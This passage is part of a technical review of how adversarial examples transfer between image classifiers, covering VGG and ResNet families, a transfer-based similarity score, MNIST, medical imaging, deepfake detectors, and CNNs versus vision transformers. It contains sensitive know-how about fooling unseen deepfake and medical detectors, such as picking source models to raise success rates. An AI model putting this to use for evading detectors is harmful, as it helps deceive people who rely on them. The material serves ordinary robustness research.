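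With untargeted I-FGSM at the largest budget, transfer between networks of different depths within the VGG, ResNet or DenseNet family was close to 100%. Transfer from ResNet and DenseNet to other families could be much lower, but examples from the two VGG networks transferred well to all the other networks, whichever attack Su and colleagues used. Other networks' examples did not always transfer well to VGG. Inception-v2's rarely fooled it, for instance, even though VGG-16's often fooled Inception-v2.

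The paper suggests, but does not test, that VGG is a good source because it consists of plain convolutional layers, which later designs build on. In the 2016 matrix, VGG-16 was no better a source than ResNet-152, and both averaged 85%.

In the 2016 matrix, attacks with large perturbations also transferred no better within an architecture family than outside it, whereas Su and colleagues found a clear family advantage at even larger perturbations. Perturbation size alone therefore cannot explain when family affects transfer. One difference is that the 2016 study had only one family with more than one member and two networks outside it. The studies also used different attacks, and I-FGSM tends to overfit to its source model.

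Attacks that minimize the size of the change transferred worst. Su and colleagues tested two, C&W and EAD-L1, which balance the size of the change against success on the source. Raising their confidence setting, which pushes the image further past the point where the source's prediction changes, improved transfer, but both still did worse than I-FGSM. This fits the 2016 result for small changes, where attacks fooled the source on every image but transferred little.

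The networks in the study take images of different sizes, and Su and colleagues found that resizing an adversarial example can greatly reduce transfer. They therefore cropped images that were too large for the target network and added a white border to those that were too small.

The paper's definition of transfer also includes images that the target already misclassifies. The 18 networks range in accuracy from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet, so part of the smallest MobileNet's apparent vulnerability is low accuracy. Low accuracy cannot explain why attacks crafted on VGG transfer better than attacks from other sources to the same targets.

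Su and colleagues proposed identifying an unknown classifier's family by submitting adversarial examples made on several known families and seeing which family's examples work best. VGG examples could complicate this, since in the same study they worked well on nearly every classifier.

### Sixty-nine networks at 8/255

Hwang and colleagues used transfer to measure how similar two networks are. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83% from the PyTorch Image Models library. They attacked each classifier on 5,000 validation images, using untargeted PGD with 50 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each pair of networks, they counted only images that both classify correctly.

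Their score, called Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), combines the rates in both directions:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \ln\left[\max\left\{\epsilon_s,\; 100 \times \frac{t_{A,B}+t_{B,A}}{2}\right\}\right]$$

Here $t_{A,B}$ is the both-correct rate from network $A$ to network $B$, as a fraction, and $t_{B,A}$ is the rate in the other direction. The small constant $\epsilon_s$ is there only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A network paired with itself scores about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, because an attack nearly always fools the network it was made on.

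Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the two-way transfer rate in percent. The average score between the 69 networks is 2.73, which converts to about 15%. Any drop of 0.69 in the score halves the rate.

Converting an average of logarithms back to a rate gives a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever the rates vary. For example, rates of 5% and 45% have a geometric mean of 15% and an ordinary average of 25%. The ordinary average over the 69 networks must therefore be higher than 15%, but we can't calculate how much higher from the average score alone.

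Sampling error is small. Hwang and colleagues repeated the measurement for one pair, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, on ten different sets of 5,000 images. The standard deviation of the two-way rate was 0.77 percentage points, compared with 1.88 points for sets of 500 images.

The choice of attack matters more. On eight of the networks, scores from PGD correlated at 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM also ranked the pairs much as PGD did. But correlation only measures whether the same pairs score high or low, so it would stay the same if a stronger attack doubled every rate.

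The 15% average therefore applies to plain PGD at a moderate budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports weak transfer for plain PGD, except when both classifiers are adversarially trained.

### Retraining the same architecture

Hwang and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture to find out how much of the difference comes from architecture. They used ResNet-50 (a CNN) and ViT-S (a small vision transformer). The table shows the average scores, with the corresponding two-way transfer rates in brackets.

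| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (all 69 networks) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

For the first row, Hwang and colleagues trained 21 ResNet-50s and 16 ViT-S networks from different random starts. An attack on one network fooled another of the same architecture about two thirds of the time. This rate is a useful baseline for the others because it applies to an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training procedure but not its weights. With this attack and budget, that attacker would still fail on about a third of images.

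Changing the training settings had little further effect. The 28 ResNet-50s in this comparison had learning rates from 0.1 to 5 times the standard value, different weight decay (which limits the size of the weights), and different schedules for lowering the learning rate. Training the nine ViT-S networks became unstable above the standard values, so they covered a narrower range, which may be why their score did not fall.

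Training the networks differently more than halved the rate. The 22 ResNet-50s in this group included some trained on blended or partly erased images and two that also used a very large collection of unlabelled images. The seven ViT-S networks included some first trained on unlabelled images. The networks also had different starting weights and training settings, so the rates of 26% and 31% reflect the combined effect of all these differences.

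Architecture may also account for part of the ResNet-50 result, because the group included a version called v1c. The paper lists the v1c version of the larger ResNet-101 as having three small convolutions at the input instead of the standard version's single large one.

The rate across architectures is lower still, at 15%. The 69 networks also differ in training, so architecture is not the only cause. But Hwang and colleagues excluded networks with extra data or unusual training methods from the 69, while deliberately including some in the training-regime groups. Training therefore probably varies less among the 69 than within those groups, yet attacks transfer less often among the 69. This supports the paper's conclusion that architecture separates networks more than training does.

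### Ten clusters of networks

Hwang and colleagues then sorted the 69 networks into ten groups, a number they chose in advance, with high transfer within each group and lower transfer between groups. They used spectral clustering, which treats the scores as the strengths of links in a graph. The method uses these links to compute ten coordinates for each network, then groups networks whose coordinates are close.

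| Cluster | Networks | Examples | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | ViT-S, DeiT-B, ResMLP-S24 | Input split into patches of 16 by 16 pixels |
| 2 | 8 | Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, ConvNeXt-T | Input split into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, mostly transformers |
| 3 | 7 | XCiT-M24, PiT-B, Visformer-S | Mostly transformers and CNN-transformer hybrids |
| 4 | 6 | HaloNet-50, BoTNet-26 | CNNs, mostly with self-attention layers |
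| 5 | 6 | SE-BoTNet-33, ECA-Net-33 | CNNs, mostly with self-attention or weighting of channels |
| 6 | 12 | ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, Xception-65 | ResNets and related CNNs |
| 7 | 6 | EfficientNet-B2, RegNetY-32 | Designs that came from automated search |
| 8 | 6 | NFNet-L0, ConvMixer, PoolFormer-M48 | Mixed |
| 9 | 7 | ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, HRNet-W32 | Mixed |
| 10 | 4 | CSPResNet-50, NF-ResNet-50 | CNNs with 256-pixel inputs |

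The division between CNNs and transformers explains much, but not all, of the grouping. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, is in the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T. Hwang and colleagues describe every network by 13 components, and these two share 11 of them. For example, both split the image into 4-by-4 patches and use the same normalisation and activation function. They differ only in the basic architecture and in whether they use depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately.

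The input layer seems to matter in other cases too. ViT-S with 16-pixel patches is in cluster 1, while ViT-B with 32-pixel patches is in cluster 9, which is mostly CNNs. ResNet-101 is in cluster 6, but its v1c version, which has a different input layer, is in cluster 9. None of these comparisons completely isolates the input layer, because the networks may also differ in size or training.

To compare all 13 components at once, Hwang and colleagues trained a regression model to predict a pair's score from the components in which the two networks differ. They then shuffled the values of one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. Basic architecture had the largest effect. The design of the input layer and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions and attention layers. Depthwise convolution had little effect.

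A weakness of the regression is that shuffling cannot fully separate the effects of components that usually occur together. Transformers, for instance, nearly always use the same type of normalisation and the same activation function.

The effect of input resolution could also come from the measurement. When two networks take images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resize the adversarial example for the target, a step Su and colleagues avoided because it reduces transfer. Clusters 4, 5 and 10 contain only networks with 256-pixel inputs, while most other networks take 224-pixel inputs. Resizing may have lowered transfer between these groups and made their designs look less alike than they are. A rerun with cropping and padding, or with all networks at one resolution, could show how much of the clustering remains.

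The clusters did correctly place two networks from outside the set of 69. A second ResNeXt-50, trained by other developers, fell in the same cluster as the first. A DeiT-S trained partly on another network's predictions fell in the same cluster as the ordinary DeiT-S. But this covers only two networks, and each is a close variant of one in the set.

### Which networks the 15% describes

Hwang and colleagues included only networks with accuracy between 79% and 83%, which prevented large differences in accuracy from affecting the scores. This limit excludes all five networks from the 2016 study and all but three of Su and colleagues' 18. VGG, the source whose examples transferred most widely in 2018, is not accurate enough to be included, so the 69-network matrix does not test that result.

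Two networks with the same name may have different transfer rates, even at the same budget. The ResNet-50 in the 2016 study has an accuracy of 72.5%, while the one in the 69-network set must reach at least 79%, so the two have different weights.

The selection also excludes networks trained on data beyond ImageNet and networks with inputs smaller than 200 pixels or larger than 300. An attacker may well use one of these networks as a source or face one as a target. The 15% average does not directly estimate transfer in those cases, and the training-regime comparison suggests that different data or training methods can lower transfer even between networks of the same design.

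### Rates in each direction

SAT averages the rates in both directions, so it cannot show which of two networks is the better source. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, Mahmood and colleagues measured rates of 23.8% one way and 44.0% the other. SAT would average these to 33.9% and give the pair a score of 3.52, the same score it would give a pair with 33.9% in both directions.

Hwang and colleagues propose a score for new networks that takes less computation than the two-way score because it only tests examples made on the new network against existing ones. Across pairs, this one-way score has a correlation of 0.82 with the two-way score, which provides some evidence of how much the direction of transfer matters.

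That sounds high, but the one-way rate is itself half of the two-way average. If the rates in the two directions vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation $r$ between one direction and the average of both is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If the transfer rates in the two directions were unrelated, the value would therefore still be 0.71. A value of 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between them. This is a rough estimate, because the formula applies to the rates themselves and Hwang and colleagues compared the logarithms of the rates. But it suggests that a high rate from one network to another is weak evidence of a high rate in reverse. An attacker choosing a source model therefore needs the one-way rates.

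## Does transfer depend on a shared random seed, training set or pretraining?

Attacks transfer more often between networks that share training data or pretraining, but some still succeed when the networks share neither. Even a new random seed can stop an attack from transferring. In Hwang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, about a third of adversarial examples failed on a copy of the source network that differed only in its starting weights. The effects of shared training data and pretraining depend on the attack. In a 2026 study of 60 deepfake detectors, sharing training data raised the transfer rate by 3 percentage points with one attack and by 19 with another.

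### Disjoint training sets on MNIST

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make an MNIST network mislabel an image, with no fixed limit on its size. They report the distortion as the root mean square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.06 is about 15 on the 0–255 scale.

In their first experiment, the networks shared training images but differed in their layers or weight decay. Transfer depended heavily on how much distortion was needed to fool the source network. Examples from three linear classifiers fooled a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 2% of images at a distortion of 0.062, 36% at 0.1 and 48% at 0.14.

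Szegedy and colleagues tested the effect of training data by splitting the 60,000 training images in half. They trained networks A and B on one half and C on the other. A and C have two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B has layers of 123 and 456. The table shows how often each target misclassified altered test images, first at the smallest distortion that fooled the source and then with the same change scaled up to a distortion of 0.1.

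| Source → target | Training half | Layer sizes | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Same | Different | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | Same | Different | 6.3% | 96% |
| A → C | Different | Same | 5.9% | 43% |
| C → A | Different | Same | 8.2% | 27% |
| B → C | Different | Different | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → B | Different | Different | 8.2% | 50% |

With perturbations of size 0.1, adversarial examples transfer at an average rate of 97% between networks trained on the same half of the data and 36% between networks trained on different halves. Random noise of that size causes errors on less than 3% of images. Sharing training data matters more than sharing layer sizes here, since network A's examples transfer far more often to B, which was trained on the same half, than to C, which has the same layer sizes. But these results come from one split and three networks, and the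 rates between A and C differ by 16 points depending on the direction.

Measurements in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) may explain the jump in transfer rates between distortions of 0.06 and 0.1. On average, an MNIST image had to move 1.64 in an adversarial direction before a neural network's prediction changed, and this distance differed by 0.32 between two networks. An image pushed just past the source's boundary can therefore stop short of the target's, but about a fifth more distance is usually enough to cross both. On a 784-pixel image, a distortion of 0.06 is a distance of about 1.7, while 0.1 is 2.8. If Szegedy and colleagues' networks were similar, the lower rates between networks trained on different halves of the data would mean that different training data moves the boundaries further apart.

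Models' decision boundaries are not always this close. Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although neither kind of model is robust.

Papernot and colleagues split MNIST's 50,000 training images into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained a neural network, a logistic regression model, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on each set. With FGSM at a budget of 0.3, more than 94% of examples transferred between logistic regression models and at least 49% between neural networks. The other three types were somewhat more resistant to examples from their own type. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between models trained on entirely different images, but the experiment had no pairs of the same type trained on the same set, so it doesn't show how much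 changing the images reduces transfer.

To measure transfer between types of classifier, Papernot and colleagues trained one classifier of each type on all 50,000 images and lowered the FGSM budget to 0.25. The decision tree misclassified 47% to 89% of examples and the neural network 0.8% to 38%, depending on which classifier the examples were made on. The neural network's rates are below the 49% minimum for transfer between networks trained on disjoint data, which suggests that the type of classifier matters more than whether they share training images. The comparison is loose because the budget and training set size also changed, and examples made on the decision tree were perturbed much less than the others.

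### Sixty deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of three factors:

- **Backbone**, here the network architecture: three CNNs (EfficientNet-B4, ResNet-34 and Xception) and three transformers (Swin-T, DeiT-S and ViT-B/16).
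- **Pretraining**, the earlier task on which the network learned its initial weights: ImageNet classification or face recognition.
- **Training data**: swapped faces, faces with another person's expressions, edited faces, wholly synthetic faces, or all four. The authentic images are the same in every set.

Each of the 60 detectors was attacked on 2,000 manipulated images with a budget of 8/255, and the resulting images were tested on the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors per attack. An attack succeeds if the target labels the image as manipulated before the attack and as authentic after it.

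One attack was a version of AutoAttack that combines three methods, including a form of PGD. The other, CW-EOT, is a Carlini-Wagner attack, which lowers the source model's score for the "manipulated" label until it is below the decision threshold by a set margin. At each of 100 steps, CW-EOT averages over ten copies of the image with small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and noise. Both attacks fooled the source model more than 99% of the time on average, but the mean transfer rate was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

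Simple averages could mix up the factors, so Mamede and colleagues compared matched pairs. To measure the effect of the backbone, they fixed the pretraining and training data of both source and target. For example, one group contains every pair with an ImageNet-pretrained source trained on swapped faces and a face-recognition-pretrained target trained on edited faces. Of its 36 pairs, 6 share a backbone and 30 do not. The effect of a shared backbone is the difference between the two mean success rates, averaged over all groups:

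$$\Delta = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\bar{R}_{h}^{\,\text{same}} - \bar{R}_{h}^{\,\text{different}}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of groups, and $\bar{R}_h$ is the mean success rate in group $h$ for pairs with the same or different backbones. There are 100 possible groups, but in ten of them a pair with the same backbone would be a detector attacking itself, so leaving these out gives $H = 90$. The same method applies to the other factors.

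The table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row compares only pairs with different backbones.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
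| Architecture family (CNN or transformer) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

All eight effects remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, as do the differences between the attacks for backbone, pretraining and training data. The order of the effects within CW-EOT is less certain because the intervals for pretraining and training data overlap widely.

Overlapping training data does not guarantee high transfer. With CW-EOT, transfer between detectors trained on all four kinds of fake and detectors trained on only one kind was 13% to 14% when that kind was edited faces, and 24% to 34% for the other three kinds.

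Mamede and colleagues trained each combination once, with the same seed, so their study cannot show how much the rates would vary with retraining and has no pair of models that differ only in seed.

### Why the ranking depends on the attack

Part of the difference between attacks arises because CW-EOT examples transfer 2.7 times as often as AutoAttack examples. Shared pretraining adds more percentage points with CW-EOT, but its effect is about the same relative to each attack's mean transfer rate, at 1.3 times the mean for AutoAttack and 1.1 times for CW-EOT. The relative effects of the other two factors do change between attacks. A shared backbone adds 3.1 times the mean for AutoAttack and 0.7 times for CW-EOT, while shared training data adds 0.4 times the mean for AutoAttack and 1.0 times for CW-EOT.

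Mamede and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit different similarities between detectors. Detectors with the same backbone may respond similarly to small pixel changes even if they were trained differently, while detectors trained on the same data may rely on the same visual cues even if their architectures differ. They did not measure gradients or internal features to test this.

The idea is plausible because the random transformations, like DIM's random resizing and padding, favour perturbations that still work when the image moves slightly. Such perturbations probably depend less on the backbone.

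But CW-EOT also pushes images past the source's threshold by a set margin, and the MNIST results show that a little extra distance can help transfer a lot. Running the Carlini-Wagner attack without the transformations would separate their effect from that of the margin.

### Choosing among many sources

A mean transfer rate measures how often an attack succeeds when the attacker picks one source at random. Mamede and colleagues also calculated how often at least one source would work. For each image and target, they counted a success if either attack, computed on any of the other 59 detectors, fooled the target. The mean success rate was 96.4%.

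In a stricter test, they excluded sources that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. The mean fell to 64.5% with both attacks, 62.6% with CW-EOT alone and 29.7% with AutoAttack alone.

These rates are upper limits, because an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version of an image works. Even the stricter test leaves 30 or 40 sources per target, so each image gets 60 or 80 attempts. It also allows sources that share the target's pretraining, so the 64.5% does not apply to an attacker who cannot match that pretraining.

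### How shared pretraining helps an attack

Only networks with the same architecture can start from identical pretrained weights, but networks with different architectures may still retain similar features if they learned from the same images.

The 60-detector study provides evidence that identical weights do not fully explain the effect of shared pretraining. Of the 870 matched groups for pretraining, 750 pair different backbones. Even if shared pretraining raised success by 100 points in each of the other 120, those groups would account for less than 14 points of the 21.25-point increase with CW-EOT.

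In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested how pretraining affects transfer on three kinds of medical image. They trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 from either random or ImageNet-pretrained weights, then attacked them with FGSM and PGD at a budget of about 2.5/255. They report the target's AUC instead of a transfer rate. For a two-class task, AUC is the probability that the model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. Chance is 0.5, and a lower AUC under attack means more transfer.

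| Architecture | Pretrained on ImageNet | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Yes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | No | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | Both networks | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Neither network | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different | Both networks | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Neither network | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Pretraining both networks on ImageNet made attacks much more effective on eye photographs and X-rays, even between different architectures, but less effective on lymph node tissue, the only task on which pretraining did not improve clean accuracy. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks retain more of their ImageNet features when these help with the new task. This explanation fits the results, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

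Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* that knowing the target's exact pretrained weights helps an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the target was fine-tuned.

The type of pretraining also affects transfer. Supervised pretraining uses labelled images, while self-supervised pretraining uses a task made from unlabelled ones, such as producing similar outputs for two altered copies of a picture. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) compares supervised transformers with ones trained by DINO, a self-supervised method, under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.03 on ImageNet. Self-supervision increased transfer between transformers and a ResNet-50 in both directions, and DINO transformers were especially vulnerable to attacks made using other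 DINO transformers.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), however, found that attacks on networks trained by contrastive learning, another self-supervised method, transferred poorly to supervised networks. This is partly because the paper computed the attacks with the contrastive loss, which includes heavy random alterations of the image and an extra output module, neither of which the supervised loss uses. Removing one or both made the attacks more successful, although attacks that used the supervised loss remained much stronger. A low transfer rate between the two kinds of network therefore does not necessarily mean that they learned different features.

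*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) keeps the architecture fixed and changes the pretraining. Its targets are built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Source networks trained only to classify images were much less effective against these targets than sources trained on captions. Training the caption-trained sources further on a different task, ImageNet classification, made them even more effective.

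### Training images from different places

Bortsova and colleagues also measured the effect of training data separately from pretraining. They split each medical dataset into random halves and trained all the networks in this test from random weights. When source and target had the same architecture, training them on different halves raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 for eye photographs, 0.48 to 0.56 for X-rays and 0.41 to 0.67 for tissue. When the architectures also differed, training on different halves had a clear effect only for eye photographs.

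An attacker's dataset and a company's are likely to differ more than random halves of one collection do. For *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues therefore collected images separately from Bing and Google for three two-class tasks: bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each dataset with four different class ratios, making 72 models. The perturbation budget could be as high as 0.3 (about 77/255).

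Alecci and colleagues tested seven attacks, which succeeded more often when the source and target models had the same architecture, even if the models were trained on images from different search engines. Attacks between different architectures mostly failed. The team fine-tuned standard networks, so models with the same architecture probably also shared pretrained weights, which may explain part of this advantage.

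The study provides less evidence about the effect of the data source. Its statistical test compares attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained models with attacks in the opposite direction. This can show that direction matters, but not how much an attacker's success rate falls when their training images come from a different source than the target's.

Class balance had a clearer effect. When the target model was trained on 20% men and 80% women, the strongest attack reliably made it label men as women but rarely made it label women as men. A network trained on unequal classes probably favours the more common label, so an attack towards that label is easier.

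*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the same framework to five deepfake detectors, all trained on the FaceForensics++ dataset. Detectors misclassified 89.8% of images that had been perturbed with PGD at 9/255 against a different detector, a far higher rate than in the 60-detector study. Shared training data may be one reason, but the two studies also used different attacks and budgets, and the 89.8% includes images that the target misclassified before the attack. The rate fell to 66.7% on images from another dataset. Serrano and colleagues call this the cross-dataset case, but they changed only the attacked images, so the drop does not show the effect of different training data.

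### From two classes to a thousand

Alecci and colleagues warn that their two-class results may not extend to tasks with more classes. One reason is that a two-class model can make only one kind of mistake on a given image, so an attack fools two deepfake detectors only if both label the fake image as authentic. An untargeted attack on two ImageNet models can succeed even if the models make different errors, as they usually did in Liu and colleagues' tests. This should make untargeted transfer easier with 1,000 classes. But deepfake detectors rely on faint traces of manipulation, which Serrano and colleagues say a small perturbation can easily disrupt.

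The size of the training-data effect is particularly unlikely to carry over. The five training sets in the 60-detector study contain different kinds of fakes, and the detectors generalise poorly between them. Those trained on one kind had a mean AUC of 0.93 on that kind, while the mean for all 60 detectors on a mixture was 0.75. Two ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, usually learn the same 1,000 classes from the same images. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) is closer to the detector study in design, since it trains pairs of networks on a smaller version of ImageNet and varies the share of classes and images they have in common.

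The AutoAttack ranking is consistent with Hwang and colleagues' finding that architecture separates ImageNet networks more than training does. But none of the attacks they compared rotates or shifts the image as CW-EOT does. Pretraining and training data could still matter more than architecture on ImageNet when the attack averages over such transformations.

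## How does transfer differ between convolutional networks and vision transformers?

Ordinary attacks usually transfer better from a vision transformer (ViT) to a convolutional network (CNN) than in the other direction. On ImageNet, this seems to be mostly because transformers are harder to fool, but rates vary so much within each family that family alone is a poor predictor of transfer. The best recent attacks have nearly eliminated the difference between families. In one 2026 benchmark, the strongest attack on a ResNet-50 fools three other CNNs 99% of the time and four transformers 95% of the time.

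### Seven networks on ImageNet

Mahmood and colleagues compared three groups of ImageNet classifiers:

- **Vision transformers.** ViT-B-16 has 12 layers and ViT-L-16 has 24, and both use patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A second ViT-L-16 takes images 512 pixels wide instead of 224.
- **Big Transfer models (BiT).** These are ResNets that, like the transformers, first learned from ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images.
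- **Ordinary ResNets.** ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 had no such pretraining.

For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks classify correctly. They attacked the source with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM at a budget of 0.062 (about 16/255) and reported the highest of the three transfer rates. The table gives these rates in percent.

| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-152x4 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-16 (512) |
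|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 86.7 | 55.3 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.4 | – | 54.1 | 26.8 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| BiT-50x1 | 24.7 | 18.7 | – | 24.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| BiT-152x4 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 28.0 | – | 8.2 | 7.6 | 13.5 |
| ViT-B-16 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | – | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 90.9 | – | 64.5 |
| ViT-L-16 (512) | 28.4 | 23.2 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 43.4 | – |

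The rates of 23.8% from ResNet-50 to ViT-B-16 and 44.0% back are too far apart for chance to explain the difference.

The CNNs also differ among themselves, however. BiT-50x1 is a 50-layer ResNet like ResNet-50, but its examples fool ViT-B-16 only 9.8% of the time, even though PGD and MI-FGSM both fooled BiT-50x1 itself on every image. Its examples also transfer poorly to other CNNs, fooling ResNet-50 and the larger BiT only about 25% of the time each. Transfer is more asymmetric between the two 50-layer CNNs than between ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, at 55.3% from ResNet-50 to BiT-50x1 and 24.7% in the other direction. Hwang and colleagues' clusters also mix the two families, grouping the CNN ConvNeXt-T with the transformer Swin-T.

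On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), adversarial examples transferred between separately trained copies of the same network at rates from 85.7% to 100% across eight networks. Ordinary ResNets had the two lowest rates. The transformers and BiT models probably started from the same pretrained weights as their copies, which would make the copies more alike than networks trained from scratch.

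### Strong sources or resistant targets?

Transformers may be better sources of adversarial examples than ResNets, or they may be harder targets. Either could explain why examples made on transformers fool ResNets more often than the reverse. The BiT models can help separate the two explanations, because examples from both groups were tested on BiT models and examples made on BiT models were tested on both groups.

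A simple model treats each transfer rate as a product of three factors:

$$t_{i,j} \approx k_{ij}\, s_i\, v_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of source $i$, $v_j$ is the vulnerability of target $j$, and $k_{ij}$ is the similarity of the pair, which is the same in both directions. For a transformer $V$ and a ResNet $R$, the similarity cancels out of the ratio between the two directions. A BiT model $B$ then gives an estimate of what remains:

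$$\frac{t_{V,R}}{t_{R,V}} = \frac{s_V}{s_R}\cdot\frac{v_R}{v_V} \approx \frac{t_{V,B}}{t_{R,B}}\cdot\frac{t_{B,R}}{t_{B,V}}$$

With BiT-50x1 as the reference model, ViT-B-16 is a somewhat weaker source than ResNet-50 (a source factor of 40.8/55.3, or 0.74) but a much harder target (a target factor of 24.7/9.8, or 2.52). The product of the two factors is 1.86, and the observed ratio is 44.0/23.8, or 1.85. By this measure, ViT-B-16's resistance accounts for the whole asymmetry. With BiT-152x4 as the reference model, the source factor rises to 1.12 and the target factor falls to 1.84, so resistance is still the larger part.

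The next table applies the method to group averages on all three datasets that Mahmood and colleagues tested. The CIFAR averages leave out a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer.

| Dataset | ViT → ResNet | ResNet → ViT | Observed ratio | Source factor | Target factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 1.55 | 0.81 | 1.78 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7% | 6.8% | 2.31 | 2.93 | 0.78 | 2.29 |
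| CIFAR-100 | 10.8% | 20.0% | 0.54 | 1.80 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

On CIFAR-10, transformers appear to be strong sources of adversarial examples and slightly easier targets than ResNets. On CIFAR-100, the asymmetry reverses, and adversarial examples from ResNets fool transformers about twice as often as those from transformers fool ResNets.

Image size may explain the CIFAR results. One of the transformers uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a whole CIFAR image, so the transformers almost certainly work on enlarged copies. If the ordinary ResNets take the images at their original size, a perturbation computed on an enlarged copy has to be shrunk before it reaches them, which could weaken it. This would make the ResNets look resistant to both transformer and BiT examples.

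A separate CIFAR-10 experiment supports this explanation. Mahmood and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks, which are ordinary CNNs, on a tenth of the training images, with labels taken from the target model. They then used MI-FGSM on these networks to generate adversarial images. The images transferred far better to ResNet-56, whose accuracy on them was 22.6%, than to ViT-B-16, whose accuracy was 79.9%.

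The ImageNet split is more credible but still approximate. How similar the groups are affects each factor but not their product. BiT models are ResNets, so they may share more weaknesses with ordinary ResNets than with transformers. The split would then understate the transformers' strength as sources and overstate their resistance. If BiT models were about 1.5 times as similar to ResNets as to transformers, the two factors would contribute equally.

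### Pretraining, accuracy, resolution and patch size

ViT-B-16 was trained on far more images than ResNet-50 and has a higher clean accuracy, at 80.3% compared with 74.5%. BiT-50x1 is a CNN pretrained on the same collection as ViT-B-16, and its clean accuracy is 79.9%. The transfer rate is 40.8% from ViT-B-16 to BiT-50x1 and 9.8% in the other direction, an even larger asymmetry than with ResNet-50. More pretraining data and higher accuracy therefore cannot be the only reasons that transformers resist attacks from CNNs.

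Pretraining affects how well a transformer works as a source. To attack ViT-L-16 on CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues trained a ViT-B-32 on a tenth of the training images, again using the target's labels. Adversarial examples from this source left ViT-L-16 with 92.4% accuracy when the source had no pretraining, and 53.0% when it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. A VGG-16 without pretraining was a better source than the ViT-B-32 without pretraining, leaving 84.4%. Pretraining may help partly by making the source more accurate, since transformers learn poorly from so few images, and partly because the source then shares the target's pretraining data.

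Input resolution matters as much as model family in the ImageNet matrix. Adversarial examples made on ViT-L-16 fool ViT-B-16 on 90.9% of images when both models take 224-pixel inputs. Examples made on the 512-pixel version of ViT-L-16 fool it on only 28.0%, barely more than those made on ResNet-152. The drop reflects both the 512-pixel version's different weights and the shrinking of its examples to fit the target.

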